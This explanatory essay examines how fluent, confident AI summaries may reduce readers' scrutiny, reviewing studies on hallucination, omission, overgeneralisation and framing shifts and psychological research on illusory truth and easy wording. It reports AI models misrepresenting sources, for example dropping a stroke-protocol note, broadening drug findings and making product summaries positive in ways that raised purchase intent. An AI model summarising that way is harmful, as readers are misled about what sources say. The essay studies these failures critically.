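# How fluency, anchoring and satisficing affect the checking of AI summaries

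## What a reader gives up by relying on a machine-written summary

An AI summary is a short text that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes from a longer one. Such summaries now appear above search results and product reviews, and researchers are testing them on patients' records. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of US adults said they refer to AI summaries when they search online.

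A summary is *faithful* to its *source*, the longer text it condenses, if the source supports everything the summary says and the summary omits nothing that would change the reader's conclusion. Checking this takes *scrutiny*, which means comparing the summary's statements with the source or reading the source for what the summary lacks. Psychologists have described three tendencies that could reduce scrutiny. People tend to judge text as more true when it is easy to read (the effect of *processing fluency*). What they read first influences how they judge what they read later (*anchoring*). And they tend to stop searching once they find something good enough (*satisficing*). How much these tendencies matter depends on how often summaries fail, and in what way.

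### Two pages for sixty

Suppose a town councillor has to vote on the future of an old road bridge. The engineers have delivered a sixty-page report, and a colleague has used a chatbot to produce a two-page summary. She can accept the summary and vote, check a few of its statements against the report, or read all sixty pages, which will take her two hours at two minutes a page.

The two-page summary of the engineers' report can mislead its reader in four ways. The first is *contradiction*, as when the summary gives a weight limit of 18 tonnes but the engineers set it at 8. The second is an *unsupported statement*, such as that repairs will begin in spring, when the engineers gave no date. The third is *omission*, as when the summary leaves out the engineers' note on page 47 that they could not reach two of the bearings and so never inspected them. The fourth is *changed emphasis*, a fault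 of framing, which is the choice of emphasis and tone in presenting the same facts. The engineers spent ten pages on corrosion and a paragraph on the new paint, but a summary in which every sentence is true can still open with the paint and give the corrosion half a sentence.

Real summaries fail in these ways too. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared GPT-4's summaries with the emergency notes behind them. In one summary, GPT-4 reported a bedside examination as positive when it was negative. In another, it added follow-up visits to rheumatology and neurology that the note never mentioned. In a third, it left out the concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol. The team classed errors like the first as inaccuracies, because the correct value is in the source, and errors like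 the second as hallucinations, because it is not.

Spot checks work on contradictions and unsupported statements, but they work better on contradictions. The councillor can check the weight limit with one lookup. The spring start date is harder to check, because she has to confirm that no such date appears anywhere in sixty pages. Still, each error is in a sentence she can point to, and someone who knows bridges might find that sentence odd.

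A reader can't tell from a summary alone what it leaves out. If two versions of an engineers' report were identical except that only one had a passage about the bearings, a chatbot could produce the same two-page summary from either. She could verify every statement in the summary and still not learn that the passage was missing. Emphasis is also hard to check, because a summary that presents the paint as the main news could come from a report in which it was or one in which it wasn't. An experienced engineer might ask why the summary doesn't mention bearings, but she would be relying on what she already knew, and she would still have to open the report to find the answer.

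Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews because the software looks for themes that recur across reviews, and fake reviews resemble one another. A shopper who reads only the summary cannot see this.

### How accurate the summaries are

The software company Vectara publishes some of the most-quoted accuracy figures. It has models summarise a set of articles, then uses a detector program to flag summaries with content that the article does not support. In August 2025, the best models on its older test included Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 0.7% of summaries flagged, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, with 0.8%. Vectara then introduced a harder test, meant to resemble complex business use. *The Hallucination Showdown* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that on this test, in March 2026, the rate was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet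 4.6.

The rate rose tenfold because the test had become harder. Sixty pages of engineering probably resemble the harder test more than the earlier one. The detector also makes mistakes, and Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, introduces a second method because existing detectors are limited. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents supplied with the question.) More importantly, a hallucination rate counts only contradictions and unsupported statements, so a summary would not be marked down for leaving out the bearings.

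To find omissions, someone has to read the source, as the doctors working with Williams and colleagues did for 100 emergency visits. They found an inaccuracy in 10% of the summaries by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a hallucination in 42% and an omission of relevant clinical information in 47%. Only 33% had no errors. The hallucination figure is somewhat inflated because the hospital had blanked out identifying details in the notes, and fifteen of the hallucinations were GPT-4 filling in the blanks. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale that runs to 7. But two of the three errors that scored 4 or more were omissions, and one of those summaries didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol. GPT-4 was only cutting notes of about 800 words to about 235, and a model that cuts sixty pages to two has to leave out far more.

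In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven British general practitioners invent 70 patient records, each with ten consultations. A doctor and GPT-4 each summarized every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated the results. The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Accuracy was about equal, with 12 errors noted in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. GPT-4 left out important information less often but included more that was unnecessary. Raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous material 91.9% of the time for doctors and 40.5% for GPT-4. The raters weren't told who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, and all of them co-wrote the paper. The doctors needed a median of seven minutes to read a record, in a system where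 the standard appointment lasts ten, while GPT-4 took 16 seconds.

A newer study, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), found that emergency physicians rated GPT-4o higher than doctors at writing the single sentence that opens an emergency patient's note. The physicians compared the original doctor's sentence with GPT-4o's for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. On five-point scales, they gave GPT-4o 4.18 for accuracy against the doctors' 3.40, 3.69 against 3.25 for completeness, and 3.88 against 3.21 for usefulness. Their overall preferences were closer, with 50 for GPT-4o, 38 for the doctor and 11 ties.

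The design favors GPT-4o because the raters judged both sentences against the notes it had received. Those notes came from an earlier hospital stay, whereas the original doctor had also met the patient, so a rater could have mistaken something true that the doctor learned at the bedside for an invention. The team excluded twelve cases in which the doctor's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one GPT-4o had received, but smaller discrepancies may well have remained. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these two studies that a doctor who relies on an AI summary is worse off than one who relies on a colleague's.

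Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and looked for conclusions broader than those in the original. They counted a conclusion as broader if it turned a finding about particular patients into a claim about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. In one case, the source reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on specified treatments. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the finding that the drug had no effect on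 body mass index.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many summaries of these abstracts contained one, first when the model was simply asked for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
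| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for accuracy, it made the summaries less accurate for every model they tested this on except Claude. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, so a reader cannot assume that each release will reduce the problem. The newest models in the study, however, date from early 2025.

The human baseline was *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise medical articles for other doctors. Those summaries were not detectably broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. Claude was not in that comparison, and a university press office might have written broader summaries than the specialists did. The test is also strict. It counts changing "was associated" to "is associated"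 as a failure, though many readers would draw the same conclusion from both. Unquantified claims about whole categories are more worrying. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that such claims can lead people to overgeneralise, especially when different audiences interpret them differently.

### Measuring a change of tone

Peters and Chin-Yee worked from the wording of conclusions. A group at the University of California San Diego tried to measure tone and emphasis across whole summaries, and then to see what a change of tone does to people. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Six models summarised them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral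 or negative. The framing-change score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

$$\varphi_{\text{frame}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(f_c^{(i)} \neq f_s^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $f_c$ is the source's label, $f_s$ is the summary's label, $n$ is the number of texts, and $\mathbb{1}$ is one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

The second score is for summaries that lean on the source's opening. Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts and used an embedding, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. That gives a similarity between the summary and the beginning of the source, $s_b$, and between the summary and the middle, $s_m$:

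$$\psi_{\text{pri}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(s_b^{(i)} > s_m^{(i)} + 0.05\right)$$

Summaries are classed as top-heavy using a threshold of 0.05 for the gap between their similarity to the beginning of the source and their similarity to the middle. A summary with similarities of 0.90 and 0.84 therefore counts as top-heavy, while one with 0.90 and 0.86 does not. The classification doesn't use the final third of the source, and the researchers called the threshold a simple heuristic in their replies to peer reviewers.

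In the latest version of the paper, from December 2025, the framing changed in 26.42% of cases and the summary over-weighted the opening in 10.12%, averaged over six models. These were GPT-3.5-turbo, which is old, and five small models of about 3 to 27 billion parameters, all far from the best chatbots of 2026. Rates varied widely between models. On product reviews, the framing-change rate ran from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. Oddly, the two most recent models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, over-weighted the opening most often, in 13% to 24% of summaries, compared with 4% to 8% for the other four.

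The 26% rate is probably less bad than it sounds, because some of it is labelling error. GPT-4o-mini, the labeller, agreed with reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled the other 8% at random, about 15% of faithful summaries would get a different label from their source, which is roughly the rate found for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models on product reviews. The true effect of labelling error should be smaller, because the errors are unlikely to be random. When GPT-4o-mini mislabels a review, it will often mislabel the summary the same way.

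A summary whose label differs from the original review's may not mislead the reader. In the example that Alessa and colleagues print, the owner of a Samsung tablet praises it, then complains about limited storage and dropped connections, and finally returns it. GPT-3.5's summary includes the praise, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counts as a framing change, but a shopper would arguably still get the right message. One peer reviewer objected that choosing what to stress is part of summarising, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody can say whether the models do worse than people. Alessa and colleagues conceded that they lacked this baseline, but replied that they aimed to measure what the models do, since nobody could hire enough people to write summaries on that scale.

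Researchers tried 18 ways to improve the models' summaries, and none worked in every case. Making Llama-3-8B less likely to choose negative words lowered its rate of framing changes on reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised its over-weighting of the opening from 7.0% to 18.4%.

### What a positive summary did to shoppers

The researchers recruited 70 people for the human test. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the framing. Some participants read the original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, which were neutral or negative. Others read summaries that a model had made positive. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy the product 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews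 and 83.7% of the time after reading the summaries. Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

That is a large effect, and it shows that a change of tone can affect a decision, but it applies to a rare kind of summary. For the four models whose shifts Alessa and colleagues broke down by direction, only about 4% of product-review summaries moved from neutral or negative to positive. The most common shift was from positive to neutral. The test also lacked a third group reading faithful summaries of the same reviews, which would have separated the effect of the tone from the effect of reading something shorter and tidier. And because people read either the review or the summary, the test doesn't show how many would have noticed the change if they could easily have opened the review.

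Some of the press coverage also misreported the study. Live Science reported that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but that figure came from a separate test in which models judged whether news items from after their training were true. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the models as leaning positive, the opposite of the most common shift in those four models' product summaries.

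### How to read an effect size

An *effect size* measures how big a difference is, whereas a test of statistical significance checks whether chance alone could easily have produced it. With enough participants, even a trivial difference becomes significant.

The same result can sound larger or smaller depending on which effect size is used. In the shopping test, the chance of buying was 83.7% after the summaries and 52.3% after the reviews, a gap of 31.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two is 1.6, so people were 60% more likely to buy after the summaries. (The paper's abstract gives "32% more likely", but that is the gap in percentage points, after rounding.) The odds of buying, which are the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying, were 5.1 after the summaries and 1.1 after the reviews, for an odds ratio of about 4.7.

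Peters and Chin-Yee found an odds ratio of 4.85 for overreach in machine summaries compared with specialist ones. This is easy to misread as meaning that about five times as many machine summaries overreached. If 30 out of 100 specialist summaries overreached, that ratio would mean about 68 out of 100 machine summaries did.

For scores and ratings, psychologists usually divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is Cohen's *d*:

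$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If one group rates a statement's truth at 3.5 on average and another at 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group gives a higher rating than about 69% of the second group. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

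## How ease of reading becomes a judgement of truth

The councillor's two-page summary is much easier to read than the engineers' sixty pages. Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in information, and many psychologists think people treat this feeling as a sign of truth. On their account, some feature of a text makes it feel easy to process, and this ease makes the reader more willing to believe the text, even if the reader doesn't know where the ease comes from.

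In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list features that affect how easily people make out words, including the contrast between print and background, the legibility of a font or handwriting, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Plain wording and a coherent order make the meaning easier to grasp. Repetition makes both the words and the meaning easier to take in, because people process a sentence faster if they have met it before. AI summaries tend to be plainly worded and well ordered, but most of the experiments use single sentences of trivia. Researchers vary how often people have seen a sentence or how sharply it stands out from the background, because neither changes what the sentence means.

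### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics and sport, and had them rate their confidence that each one was true or false. Few would have known the answers. One true statement was that the thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body (quoted in Bernstein, 2005), and one false statement was that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies (quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*). There were three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and stayed the same for the rest.

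Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher and colleagues concluded only that people seem to use how often they have met a plausible statement to judge whether it is true. As Bernstein points out, they did not explain the effect by fluency.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled the results of the studies available by then in a meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth*. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.39 when they compared people's ratings of a statement at the second encounter with their ratings at the first, and about 0.5 when they compared ratings of repeated and new statements in the same session.

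*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the newest meta-analysis and much larger, pooling 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect, measured as Hedges' *g* (a version of Cohen's *d* adjusted for small samples), was 0.57, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*. But small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person's rating of repeated statements is higher than about 64% of people's ratings of new ones.

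The effect varied a lot around this average. For news headlines it was only 0.17, perhaps because researchers who use headlines don't always choose ambiguous ones, or because the look of a social media post makes people more careful. The effect was about as strong for false statements as for true ones. It was at least as large when studies paraphrased a statement as when they repeated it verbatim, though only 16 of the 366 results came from paraphrases.

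People who read summaries will often see the same claim twice in different words. If the councillor reads about the weight limit in the summary and then finds it in the engineers' report, she is right to be more confident in it. If she instead sees it again in an email from a colleague who read the same summary, she has learned nothing new about the bridge, but the experiments suggest that she will probably still become a little more confident.

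### Whether ease explains the effect of repetition

Repetition makes a sentence easier to read, but people may also remember seeing the sentence and count that in its favour. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, treat this deliberate use of memory as a source of the truth effect separate from fluency. Ye and colleagues describe another explanation, the *referential theory*, in which a statement seems true when the ideas in it connect to things already in memory and those connections fit together. Repeating the statement strengthens the connections. The theory also predicts that a repeated statement will be easier to process, so it is hard to tell apart from the fluency account.

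*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses response times with a *diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally moves up and down at random but also drifts in one direction, and the person answers when it reaches an upper limit for "true" or a lower limit for "false". Repetition could make "true" more likely by starting the tally closer to the upper limit or by making it drift upwards faster. It could also shorten the time spent on everything besides deciding, such as reading the words and pressing the key.

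In an experiment with 75 people, Stump and colleagues found all three changes, each weaker after a week than after ten minutes. They then showed 81 people a question followed by a one-word answer, to time the reading and the decision separately. People read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true" from the start, but the tally no longer drifted faster once the answer appeared. The tally did drift faster when the researchers included the reading time, which may mean that people had begun to decide while reading the question.

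Repetition makes statements easier to read and makes people more likely to judge them true. The results fit the fluency account, but they don't prove that easier reading causes the change in judgement. A better test would make a statement easier to read without repeating it.

### Statements in clearer print

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about which country a city is in, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students called the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones about as often as chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier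 to process is likely to make it seem truer.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from a small effect. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at 0.13, about a quarter of the figure they give for repetition. Other results vary widely. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, found effects of print contrast between 1.09 and 1.65, which would be very large. But *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies that found no effect. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so these were easier to process, but participants were no more likely to believe them. When the researchers combined their results with the published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

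An earlier study found that people believe a statement more if it uses concrete language. Henderson repeated the study for a doctoral thesis, publishing the plan in advance, and the results cast doubt on the finding.

The strong evidence that ease of reading makes claims seem truer comes from repetition, which may work partly through memory, whereas a summary is easy to read the first time. This is a real weakness in the case against AI summaries. However, print contrast affects only how easily people make out the letters. A good summary makes an argument easier to follow, which could well matter more, and experiments with AI-written text test that more directly.

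### Whether knowledge protects the reader

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who already know whether it is true. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found this effect even when a later quiz confirmed that the participant knew the right answer. Early researchers had assumed that repetition only affects people who don't know the answer.

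Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of what people do when they judge a statement. In the first model, people search their memory, and they rely on ease only if the search fails. In the second, people who find a statement easy call it true straight away, and they search their memory only if it doesn't feel easy. Let $K$ be the chance that memory supplies the right answer, $F$ the chance that ease leads someone to answer "true", and $G$ the chance that someone who is guessing says "true". The chance that a person wrongly accepts a false statement is then:

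$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

$$P_{\text{ease first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

The two models' predictions differ most for things people know well. Suppose people remember the answer 90% of the time, say "true" half the time when they guess, and repetition raises $F$, the chance that they rely on ease of reading, from 10% to 20%. Repetition then raises the chance that they accept a false statement from 5.5% to 6% if they consult their knowledge first, and from 14.5% to 24% if they rely on ease first. Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better.

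Ten years later, *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputed this. In the knowledge-first model that Fazio and colleagues tested, different parameter values could produce identical predictions. The model also assumed that people recognise false statements as easily as true ones. After the researchers fixed both problems, the two models did about equally well on seven existing datasets.

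A later experiment was designed to distinguish between the models. In it, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged whether 120 statements, including those 60, were true. Some of the false statements were plausible and others were absurd. The ease-first model predicts that repetition should make absurd statements seem truer by as much as any others. The effect of repetition was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for absurd ones, and only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

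A second experiment gave less clear results. Before each statement, 126 students saw either a useful or an irrelevant hint. For the false claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Useful hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but didn't shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, though neither fit well by the usual statistical test.

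Knowledge seems to weaken the effect but not always remove it, since repetition made even absurd statements seem slightly more true. An engineer reading about bridges may therefore have some protection. But the councillor asked for a summary because she doesn't know what the report contains, and she has little knowledge to check most of its statements against.

### Ease as a learned cue

Unkelbach argues that believing something because it is easy to read is a reasonable habit. In everyday life, true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones. People learn this from experience and then use ease to judge statements they can't check. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) trace the idea to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people use cues they can observe to judge things they can't, much as someone who sees dark clouds expects rain.

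Silva and colleagues give two reasons why repetition, at least, should correlate with truth. First, people mostly tell each other things they believe. Second, a fact has one true version but many possible false ones, so if the ice cream cone was invented in 1924, a person should hear that date more often than any particular wrong date.

If people learned to associate ease of reading with truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach gave participants statements that were easy to judge, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each answer whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. Participants then judged harder statements, such as "Methuselah was Noah's grandfather", without feedback. They called the faint statements true more often than the clear ones. In another of Unkelbach's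 experiments, participants trained with colours also tended to trust new statements over repeated ones.

The effect of repetition may be harder to unlearn than the effect of clear print. When Silva and colleagues ran the training with 45 undergraduates, they found it harder to reverse the effect by repeating the false statements than by printing them clearly. In their second experiment, which varied colour and repetition together, what participants learned about colour did not carry over to repetition. The samples were small, but the result makes sense if a few minutes of training cannot easily undo a lifetime of learning to trust what we hear often.

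The account also assumes that true statements feel easier to process. In five experiments with 712 participants, people found true statements easier to read than false ones, and correct sums easier to read or listen to than incorrect ones. Familiarity with the statements did not explain the difference. But in a large replication, true statements were more legible than false ones only when people knew whether the statements were true.

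People can learn to associate ease of processing with truth from statements they already know to be true, and then apply that association to statements they know nothing about. Repetition could still help them judge whether those unfamiliar statements are true, for the reasons Silva and colleagues give, but legibility probably won't.

### What happens when everything is easy to read

A made-up example shows how much a reader might be misled. Suppose that true statements are on average half a standard deviation more fluent than false ones, and that fluency follows a bell curve of the same width for both. Write $d$ for the gap between the averages and $x$ for how far a statement lies above the midpoint between them, both in standard deviations. By Bayes' rule, a reader who notices how fluent a statement is should update like this:

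$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid x)}{P(\text{false} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times e^{dx}$$

If the reader starts at 50% and the statement is one standard deviation above the midpoint, the odds rise from 1 to $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which is a belief of about 62%. A statement one standard deviation below the midpoint would lower the belief to 38%. Both changes are correct as long as the half-standard-deviation gap is real.

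If a writer polishes every statement until its fluency is one standard deviation above the midpoint, whether or not it is true, fluency no longer helps the reader tell true statements from false ones, and the reader should stay at 50%. A reader who still uses the old rule will move to 62% on every statement, including the false ones.

A reader of AI summaries will usually start well above 50%, since most statements in a summary are accurate. If the councillor starts at 90%, the same rule takes her to about 94%. Her estimate of the chance that the statement is wrong then falls from 10% to just over 6%, a drop of more than a third. If she decides whether to open the report by asking how likely an error is, she now has less reason to open it.

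The councillor could in principle learn that fluent statements in summaries are no more reliable than clumsy ones. Unkelbach's participants learned a new rule quickly, but only because someone told them after every statement whether they were right. She gets that feedback only when she checks the source.

### When ease has less effect

One objection to this example is that readers may stop noticing ease if every statement is equally easy to read. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that ease affects judgements mainly when it differs from what people expected. They compare it to lifting a barbell that turns out to be plastic. In one study they describe, people were more likely to think they had already seen the made-up word "phrawg" than ordinary words like "bottle", although they took longer to process it. "Phrawg" looks like nonsense, but a person who says it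 aloud hears "frog", and the surprising ease feels like recognition.

Belief, too, may depend on whether some statements are easier to read than others. Wänke and Hansen report that people rated repeated statements as truer when new ones were mixed in, but not when every statement was a repeat. This could also explain why Dechêne and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared repeated statements with new ones in the same session, since a new statement may seem less true next to a familiar one. Hansen and two colleagues found in 2008 that print contrast affected judgements of truth only when it changed from one statement to the next. However, *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* failed to reproduce that result, and Ye and colleagues found too few studies without a mix of old and new statements to settle whether the effect of repetition depends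 on such a mix.

If Wänke and Hansen are right, someone who reads polished summaries all day should get used to the polish and be less swayed by it. It would sway the councillor more, because she has a dense engineering report to compare the summary with. She might also grow suspicious of the one clumsy sentence in a smooth summary, and check that instead of the fluent sentence with the wrong weight limit.

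People's goals while reading also matter, and the evidence for this is stronger. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read 60 statements about products from invented brands such as Yabu, some labelled as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the truth of those statements and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated statements as truer, and labelling a statement as advertising made no significant difference. Repetition accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings, after setting other factors aside.

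In a second experiment, another 519 people did the same thing, but also rated the truth of each statement when they first read it. This time they rated repeated and new statements as about equally true, and repetition accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Bell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the groups could have differed in other ways. But Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across many studies. The effect of repetition was 0.47 when people first read the statements passively, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task with them, and 0.10 when they judged whether the statements were true.

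Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement mentally tag it as "true" or "false", and can sometimes recall the tag later instead of relying on how easily the statement reads. Participants who had judged the statements trusted the advertising slightly less afterwards, which fits this explanation. But the tags don't seem to last. In an earlier experiment that Bell and colleagues cite, the illusory truth effect had returned after a week, even among people who had judged the statements at first reading.

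If the councillor asks whether each sentence in the summary is true as she reads it, she should be less inclined to believe it merely because she comes across it again at the meeting. If the vote is next week, that protection may be gone by then. She can also ask this question without opening the report, so asking it does not amount to scrutiny.

Not every kind of ease affects belief. In a well-known type of experiment, people asked for a few arguments for something end up more favourable to it than people asked for many, apparently because a few come to mind easily. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* applied this to news in two preregistered experiments (the researchers filed their plans before collecting data). The 128 people in the first and 135 in the second read six headlines, some real and some fake, and gave either two or six reasons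 why each might be true or might be false. The second experiment also tested a 20-second time limit.

Participants found it harder to produce six reasons than two, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on how credible they found the headlines. Credibility ratings did depend on which side they had argued, differing by about 1.3 points between people who gave reasons for a headline and people who gave reasons against it. Participants also found familiar headlines more credible, with a correlation of about 0.40. Experiments of this size could miss a small effect, and thinking up reasons is a different task from reading a summary.

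## What polished, confident machine prose does to belief

The trivia experiments varied how often people had seen a sentence or what colour it was printed in. Chatbot prose differs from an engineers' report in other ways. It uses plainer words, supports its claims with reasons and details, and rarely sounds unsure. These features usually occur together, so it is hard to know which one makes a reader trust the text. This matters because a developer could make a chatbot hedge more but is unlikely to want it to write worse.

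### Simple wording

When lay people read simplified science, they find the text more credible, become surer that they can judge its claims themselves, and feel less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the *easiness effect*, and *A new dimension of simplified science communication* cites studies from the past decade for all three findings. Readers mistake understanding a text for understanding its subject. Someone can follow every sentence of a page about bridge bearings without knowing whether the page is right.

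Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested 43 students in Germany who believed that humans cause climate change and weren't studying a related science. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activity (methane emissions and deforestation) and two to nature (the sun's cycles and changes in the earth's orbit). Each text had two versions, one full of technical terms and abbreviations and one with everyday words in their place. Both versions stated the claim itself in plain words.

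When a text fitted what the students already believed, they rated its author's credibility at 5.40 out of 7 after reading the easy version and 3.95 after the technical one. After the easy version they were also more confident in judging the claim from what they now knew (4.56 against 3.51) and less keen to find an expert and rely on that person's judgement (3.88 against 4.86). When a text contradicted their beliefs, the wording made no significant difference to these ratings. The researchers concluded that easy wording affects only how people judge claims they are inclined to accept, perhaps because disagreement, like jargon, makes readers aware of how little they know.

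That conclusion seems less well supported for agreement with the claim, which the students rated before and after reading. With texts that fitted their beliefs, agreement rose from 5.58 to 5.63 after the easy version and fell from 5.30 to 4.79 after the technical one. With texts that contradicted their beliefs, it rose from 2.63 to 3.16 after the easy version and from 2.88 to 2.95 after the technical one. In both cases, the change in agreement was about half a point more favourable with the easy version. When students already agreed, this was mainly because the technical wording lowered their agreement, as the easy wording hardly changed it.

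The councillor might therefore feel ready to vote after reading the summary, but want to phone an engineer after reading the same passage in the engineers' report, although she needs the engineer equally in both cases. She might not realise that the wording made the difference. After reading a technical text, over a third of the students mentioned that it was hard to follow when explaining their verdict. After reading an easy one, only 14% mentioned its clarity if they already agreed with the claim, and 7% if they didn't.

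Scharrer and colleagues review earlier experiments in which warning people that a topic was complex or controversial weakened the easiness effect but did not remove it. The effect also appeared when the text came from an obviously unreliable source. But these studies measured what people said they would like to do. They did not observe whether the students looked anything up, and consulting an expert is different from opening the source. It is reasonable to guess from this work that easy wording reduces scrutiny of a summary, but the studies did not test this.

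*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) provided early evidence on machine-written text. GPT-4 wrote lay summaries of papers from the journal *PNAS*, and these were simpler than the ones the journal published. People who read GPT-4's versions rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy, though less intelligent, and understood the research better. Any advice to make summaries harder to read would lose that gain in understanding. But GPT-4 wrote its summaries from scratch, so they may have differed from the published ones in content as well as simplicity.

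### Length and detail

Some summaries give much more detail than others, and readers seem to find detail convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a chatbot's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now well out of date.

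The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the person was more confident in the right one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w}\mathbb{1}\left(C_i > C_j\right)$$

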